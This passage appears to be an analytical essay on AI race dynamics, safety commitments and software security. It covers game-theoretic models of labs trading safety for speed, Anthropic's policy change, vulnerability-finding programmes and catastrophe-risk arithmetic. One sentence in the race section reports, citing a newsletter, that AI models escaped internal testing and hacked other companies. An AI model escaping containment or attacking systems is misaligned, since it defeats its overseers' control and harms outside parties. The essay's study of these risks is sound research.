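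The maintainers have coped partly by doing less. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) later announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 flaws, including the first of high severity since 2023. Since 26 October they have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that volunteers can share the work. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users have a fixed version. Premise 4 doesn't explain the change, because curl had no careless rival undercutting it. A careful team accepted a little more risk for its users because other people's AI-assisted work had taken up its time.

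## Do rival AI companies give up caution to keep pace?

Unlike the curl team, the companies that build the most powerful AI models have close competitors. They are in a race, where finishing first brings an advantage, so each is tempted to trade safety for speed. Under the irrelevance result, a firm could choose its level of care first and then compete on price. That doesn't work in a race, because a company that spends an extra month on safety tests can't recover that time by charging less.

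Much of the theory follows *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and it may give up a great deal if finishing first is valuable enough. Researchers have since modelled when companies would slow down despite the competition, and what speeds them up most.

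### When the fear of disaster restrains selfish firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down voluntarily. Each firm in their model picks a speed of development between zero and a fixed maximum, and can change it at any time. Safety, which includes both research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what current safety measures can handle. Once it goes past that limit, a disaster can happen at any time, and going further never lowers the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

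Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that the safety limit advances at half of full speed. The two firms start level, exactly at the limit. They can pace, which means advancing together at half speed without any risk, or they can race. Racing gives each firm an extra 10 points of profit growth a year from its own progress but takes away 5 because of its rival's, a net gain of 5. If going past the limit brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's results imply the following:

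- If the risk is below 5 per cent a year, pacing cannot last, because both firms earn more by racing.
- If the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent, either pacing or racing can last. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- If the risk is above 10 per cent, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot. Even against a rival that always races, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, because avoiding the risk is worth more to it than the 10 points of growth it gives up.

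In general, the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*u* − *v*) and (1 − *g*)*u*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, *u* is the profit growth a firm gets from its own development at full speed, and *v* is the profit growth it loses from its rival's. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less by staying within the safety limit. If that limit advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the boundaries in the example would fall to 2 and 4 per cent.

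Both firms in the model are indifferent actors, since they give no weight to anyone else's losses. They hold back because the disaster would ruin them too, just as a crew that has a lake to itself suffers if it catches all the fish. This restraint applies only to harms large enough to destroy the companies, and only if their managers believe in the danger. A company whose model helps criminals commit fraud may lose very little, and so may have little reason to be cautious.

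Between the two boundaries, much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff only 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to keep the race going, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, especially when firms would barely be willing to pace without it. AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than their released ones, so a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacted. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. When the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any lag, and when the risk is very low, it fails even without one. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. In the example above,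 if firms also discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, pacing can survive a lag of about eight years when the yearly risk is 8 per cent and about two years when it is 6 per cent. At 5.1 per cent, even three months is too long.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by tracking what companies have built internally. Their model also assumes that a capability creates no risk until the company deploys it, which is doubtful. According to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies.

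### The prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separated two reasons why AI companies might race: the commercial prize for leading the market, and the fact that each company counts only part of the danger it creates. If there are three companies and a catastrophe would wipe out all their future profits, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

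Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Slower progress usually lowers the danger in the model, because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. The table compares three racing labs with the same labs under a rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff.

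| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a halt. The labs still finish within six years because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. The calculation leaves out income from customers during the period and the benefits that better AI would bring to everyone else, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

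To compare the two reasons for racing, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it:

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how impatient they are for profits. *π* is the prize's share of the labs' total value at the end, and *κ* measures how much a head start helps a lab win. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three finish together.

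A racing lab's hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25 per cent, because the labs count all of the danger and one of them wins the prize however fast they go. A racing lab will therefore reject a delay unless it removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together.

Most of that hurdle comes from the prize, but the prize's share of the extra catastrophe risk is harder to state. Each lab counts only a third of the danger, which makes every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as powerful. The answer therefore depends on which of the two reasons one removes first. It also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is:

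| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk from racing, compared with a common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Share due to the prize, if one removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the prize, if one removes it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

On average, the prize matters more at the higher level of risk, while the danger labs don't take into account matters more at the lower level. Making labs pay for the danger they create would therefore do more at the lower level, because at the higher level the rewards for winning would still push them to hurry.

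All these figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability and then chose *κ* to produce that result, so the prize's large role in the hurdle is partly a consequence of that assumption. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of *κ* produces that result. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher.

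In the model, the race would also end if every lab published all its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, because each lab's work would move all of them forward together. In this ideal form of open source, selfish labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Real releases fall well short of this ideal because they come late, labs keep some of their research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

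Restraint by a single lab achieves much less. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. This gives the replacement argument some support, but a reduction of 18 percentage points would still be a very large benefit from one company's decision.

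### More rivals and cheaper computing

In Gan's main calculation, two labs would put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53 per cent. Three labs would put in 50 per cent, raising the probability to 75 per cent, and four or five would put in the maximum of 95 per cent, raising it to 81 per cent. This calculation assumes that adding labs does not change the total danger at any given speed. If each new lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

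Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence has become negative for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

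That seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms slow down when the danger is great, but the two models differ mainly in whether firms can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, so a leader that slows down can expect its rival to catch up and then stop racing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose only once, and one firm among many can do little to prevent a catastrophe. Shared danger is therefore more likely to restrain a few companies that can observe each other than a large number that cannot.

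Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer path, because its competitors then slow down too. But Gan found that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

The price of computing power matters as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Three numbers determine whether cheaper computing helps:

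- *α* measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it.
- *β* measures how quickly performance improves with the computing power spent on that.
- *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance rises.

When the companies are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and raises it if *θ* is smaller. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the computing power used for safety or performance doubles the result. If a company doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16 per cent when *θ* is 1.5 and rise by about 19 per cent when *θ* is 0.5.

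This is close to premise 2, that care gets cheaper more slowly than the activity itself. But the premise could be false for AI. If buyers refuse unsafe self-driving cars, for example, performance and safety improve together and *θ* is low or even negative. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence about how extra computing power affects safety than about how it affects performance, so their model gives a condition to test rather than a prediction.

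They also considered giving cheap computing power to only one company. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster very unlikely, because the company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Helping a company that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety, while helping one that is much more cautious usually increases it. The argument for keeping careful companies at the front is therefore much stronger for a company with a wide lead than for one just ahead of its rivals.

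### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that gives up caution because of its rivals should still be willing to take care when it is far ahead or when the others take care too. A company that is indifferent to harm has no reason to take care in either case. Looking at what AI companies have done in these situations can help tell the two apart, though this is rarely easy.

The clearest case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a reputation for caution. Its original 2023 policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without this unconditional promise.

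Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the cautious ones could no longer do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

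This is premise 4 in the company's own words, except that Anthropic acknowledged the situation it described had not yet arisen. It changed its promise because it thought a careless rival might soon force it to choose between keeping the promise and keeping its place in the market.

Other reasons had less to do with rivals. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It added that government action had been slow, and that some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for any company to provide alone. For example, a RAND report had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because a monopolist would have the same trouble interpreting an ambiguous test or keeping out the best-equipped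 spies.

The cost of existing safeguards doesn't seem to have been the problem either. Anthropic had introduced stricter ones in May 2025, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It reported that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost. It gave up a promise about future models, but the new policy commits it to keeping protections at least as strong as the existing ones.

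The new policy partly passes the test. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It also promises to delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. A company worried about rivals should be willing to wait under these conditions. However, Anthropic itself judges whether they hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In a close race, there may never be clear evidence that no competitor is near. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

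Outside observers disagreed about the motive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought competitive pressure was an oversimplified explanation but not a wrong one, and reported that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, considered the earlier caution a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself. Khlaaf thought the company had always paid too little attention to the harm that current AI does, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If that is right, competition mostly revealed priorities that Anthropic already had.

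The race models give only limited support to Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. In Gan's main calculation, a drastic slowdown by one lab still removes about a quarter of the excess risk, even though its rivals carry on. Anthropic could still be right if a lone pause also did harm that outweighed this benefit, such as the loss of safety research that only a company at the front can do. Gan's model cannot test this because it fixes the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety.

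### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and people who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

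The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage (Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is a different explanation from competitive pressure, because a company that is merely keeping up would slow down if its rivals did, while one that believes it ought to win might not.

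Anthropic announced the February change publicly and explained its reasons at length, so the accusation that it acted "quietly" is weak. The company does warn of a danger while racing towards it, as charged, but this does not establish its motive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a firm can sincerely fear a catastrophe, race anyway and ask for rules that bind everyone, but a firm that used talk of danger as advertising might behave in the same way.

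In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies in general of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Both could be right, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still take risks it would avoid if it had no rivals.

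### Calls for everyone to slow down

If rivalry stops AI companies from slowing down, they should welcome a limit that applies to all of them. Several of their leaders have said they would. Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" in or shortly before June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

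In an open letter dated July, employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing AI development. By mid-September, 1,386 employees had signed it. They did not commit to slowing down on their own.

These calls resemble DuPont's support for a global limit on CFCs while it still made them. They also fit the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm prefers to pace if the other does. But a chief executive gives up very little by expressing support. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

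Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. This objection is hard to dismiss because, in Gan's model, the common rule that cuts the risk from 75 to 6 per cent also maximises the labs' joint payoff. A company might therefore support the rule out of fear, greed or both. Gan notes that agreements between competitors about the pace of research raise questions for competition law, and treats them as different from agreements on prices or output.

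Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on how it treats companies that are behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms pace their development, the one that is behind works at full speed until it catches up, while the leader often waits for it. A rule that worked this way would remove the leaders' advantage. A rule that held every company to the same rate of progress would preserve the existing gaps, and one with expensive licensing requirements might keep new companies out. A leader's support for the first kind of rule would therefore be better evidence of concern about safety than its support for the other two.

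### The White House Accord

The companies' most formal joint commitment so far does not limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. Gan writes that each company agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

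Rivalry plausibly explains what the companies accepted. An audit that all six undergo puts none at much of a disadvantage to the others, so each can agree to it more easily than it could adopt one alone. Slowing down would be a greater sacrifice, especially if companies outside the accord carried on. But the terms don't prove that rivalry kept a limit on speed out of the agreement. The government may not have wanted one, and the companies may have worried about competition law, since even their plan to meet regularly and set safety standards could raise antitrust concerns.

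Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the accord, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. The accord could still reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety. In the model, if every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by moving computing power from customers to capability research, raising that research's share from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 per cent.

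Independent audits might also help by showing companies what their rivals have built, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to pace when they have that information. However, the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a rival may learn nothing from them. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law, which would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

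## When does amplification help careful actors as much or more?

An AI company in a race can't recover the months it uses for safety tests. In other activities, being careful is often less of a disadvantage. A tool may make it easy to be careful, or help defenders more than attackers. Customers and regulators may also reward a good safety record, and careful people usually outnumber careless and malicious ones.

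### Proofs that software will not crash

Programmers mostly check software by testing it, which can reveal faults but can't show that no other input would cause one. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote it.

For decades this kind of care was far too expensive for ordinary software. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that researchers verified in 2009. Designing and writing its 8,700 lines took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of the program, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025). In the handicap formula, the proof multiplied a careful developer's costs by about ten. The researchers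 expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take about six person-years because they could reuse their tools, but that was still nearly three times the work of writing the kernel.

Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality because users bear the harm. But even a developer who had to pay for every bug would usually have found a proof of correctness too expensive.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made software that other programs can use. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude's proofs extend those tests to every possible input below 64 megabytes.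 The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Their length matters less than it would for most AI output, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. Catalini and colleagues warned that an AI reviewer may repeat the mistakes of the AI whose work it checks, but a proof checker doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed.

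Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel always behaves as its specification requires, whereas the new proofs show only that certain programs don't crash. They also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V chip, which most computers don't use. A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a similar proof for a program on the much more common x86 chips, though human experts had to guide the AI models (Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Even after these allowances, this narrow kind of care now takes far less work, so premise 2 looks false for it.

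Some care is much harder to put into a specification. A program can meet a no-crash specification perfectly while sending its users' locations to an advertiser. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should never call software "verified" without naming the properties and assumptions involved, since even seL4 turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the world's software by ten and its "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. If so, proofs have become easier to produce at a faster rate than programs have, but probably few people are looking closely at what those proofs establish. Kleppmann expected the specification to become the hard part, although writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

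An indifferent developer still won't pay for a proof, however cheap, if all the benefit goes to others. But when proofs are cheap, other people can verify the code instead. Anthropic and Theorem verified libraries they did not own, and a patch to a library can protect the users of every program that includes it, whether or not the developers of those programs care about security.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

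Outsiders can find flaws in software, but its maintainers usually have to fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes the results. The table combines its figures for 2 November, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), with a later count of fixes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

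| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed by 2 November | 217 |
| Confirmed as patched by 30 November | 629 |

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck sharply criticises the November figures, pointing out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Anthropic's own *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had described human review as the bottleneck. As premise 2 predicts, AI sped up finding vulnerabilities far more than the stages of the work that need people.

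The figures also make the problem look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 findings are only candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. By the end of November, they had fixed about one in eight of the flaws they had been told about. The number of recorded fixes had nearly tripled in four weeks, which could mean that maintainers were working faster or that earlier fixes were recorded late. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own products, and that those fixes never appear in Anthropic's ledger.

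Organisations that employ their own engineers seem to keep up better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Anthropic reported more than 18,000 fixes in its internal systems. By contrast, small volunteer teams such as curl's must handle each report in whatever time they have. Powerful tools for finding flaws may therefore help well-funded careful actors much more than poorly funded ones.

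### When attackers and defenders both improve

An unfixed flaw is dangerous mainly if an attacker finds it too, and attackers can use similar tools. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who gains when both sides increase their efforts together. Suppose a country has enough money to wall off only half its border. The wall gives little protection, because an invader can go round it. If both sides doubled their spending, the country could close the gap, so the increase could help the defender a great deal. France had not extended its main fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany avoided them by invading through Belgium.

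Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a system has *T* flaws, of which attackers find *x* and defenders find *y*. If the two sides search independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

*x* × (*T* − *y*)/*T*

The fraction is the share of flaws that defenders have missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

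| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, better tools help attackers, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side has found half the flaws, further improvements help defenders, who have fewer left to find. If attackers found twice as many flaws as defenders until they had found them all, they would have up to 50 usable flaws out of 100 instead of 25, but improvements would still start to help defenders once defenders had found half.

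AI could bring that turning point closer or push it away. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders. But the formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and programmers using AI are writing far more code than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would clearly win in the long run only if defenders found most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

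The Glasswing figures also cast doubt on the assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a fraction *f* of those flaws, attackers can use *x* × (*T* − *fy*)/*T* flaws. With *f* at one eighth, as in Anthropic's ledger, and both sides finding all 100 flaws, attackers could still use about 88 of them. In this version of the model, more effort on both sides starts to favour defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. Many of the reports in the ledger are recent, so maintainers will probably fix a larger share in time.

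The number of known security flaws has grown. Clubic reported in November 2026, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's total had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent, but at that rate they would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with about 700 if there were half as many.

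These statistics are an imperfect test of the model. Many of the flaws existed for years before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw often leads to a fix. The total also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, which are the ones Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent. This is well below the general rate, but the numbers are small and attackers may not have had time to exploit the newest flaws.

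A more direct test came in October 2026, after security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

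SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but it had found no reports of mass attacks. Defenders seem to have prevailed in this case because they found the flaws first and many large sites reacted quickly. A single careful team can fix a language used by millions of sites, but it can't make each site's owner install the update.

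### Does a good safety record pay?

Companies that run driverless taxis depend heavily on trust, because passengers and regulators can refuse to deal with them. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. General Motors controlled Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo.

That October, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars and of initially failing to mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video, but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors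 stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo kept its permits and grew. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is right, Waymo's growth reduces the total number of injury crashes as long as more than 18 per cent of its miles replace human driving. The scale effect can benefit everyone here because the new activity replaces a more dangerous one.

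The contrast supports the idea that trust pays, but two companies are not much evidence. General Motors said it was closing the business because of the cost of expanding it and growing competition, and Cruise might have failed even without the crash. The most damage to Cruise came from a regulator that could withdraw its permit, not from passengers choosing a safer rival. Cruise was also easier to hold responsible because everyone knew whose car was involved. People who drank DuPont's PFOA didn't know whose chemical it was, and the company kept its profits for decades.

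A good average record doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unusual situations either. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a section closed for construction. One had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

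Waymo lost part of its market to these restrictions before anyone was hurt, so it had a strong commercial reason to correct the problem. A company whose mistakes outsiders could not see would face much weaker pressure.

### When one careless act is enough

If 95 per cent of the gardeners in a town use clean leaf blowers, the other 5 per cent can't do much damage to the air. Harm of this kind adds up gradually, so a large careful majority protects against it, but such a majority offers much less protection when a single act can cause a disaster.

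Suppose each actor with access to some technology has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With 10 actors, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. With 100 equally careful actors, it is 63 per cent. To keep the risk near 10 per cent with 100 actors, each would have to reduce its chance to about 0.1 per cent. A tool that gives ten times as many actors access therefore raises the total risk unless it also makes each actor about ten times less likely to cause a disaster.

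One high-risk actor can also add more risk than all the others combined. If 99 actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and one has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 28 per cent. Without that one actor it would be about 9 per cent. The calculation assumes that the actors' mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same safety system, one fault in it could affect them all, though a good shared system would lower every actor's risk.

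The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this worry much further in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the three features that define this condition: states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have very varied motives, so that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

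Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The first ones cost more than $20 billion in today's money to develop, so only governments could build them. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne bomb would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Energy therefore explains little of the weapons' high price, and no general law seems to guarantee that immense destruction must be expensive. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, a tiny share of malicious people would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

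The hypothesis doesn't require malice. Bostrom also imagines a world in which global warming is much more severe and a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful. Together, their actions devastate civilisation, an extreme scale effect that indifferent actors would be enough to produce.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and Nielsen regards it as an open question. A technology's danger also depends on what else people have invented. Fire, for instance, is much less destructive in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire service. But if the hypothesis is true, a technology could be unsafe even if most of its users are careful.

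### When careful people disagree

Careful actors can also cause harm by misjudging what is safe. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning research teams independently discover a method that could help doctors but could also help someone make a weapon. Any team can publish it alone, so even if most decide against it, the method becomes public as soon as the most optimistic team publishes.

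The risk of harmful publication rises quickly with the number of teams that can each decide to publish. Suppose that publishing would do 1 unit of net harm. Each team's estimate of the effect is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a team publishes if it expects a net benefit. One team acting alone would wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one team does so is 58 per cent with five teams and 82 per cent with ten. If five teams voted and followed the majority, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

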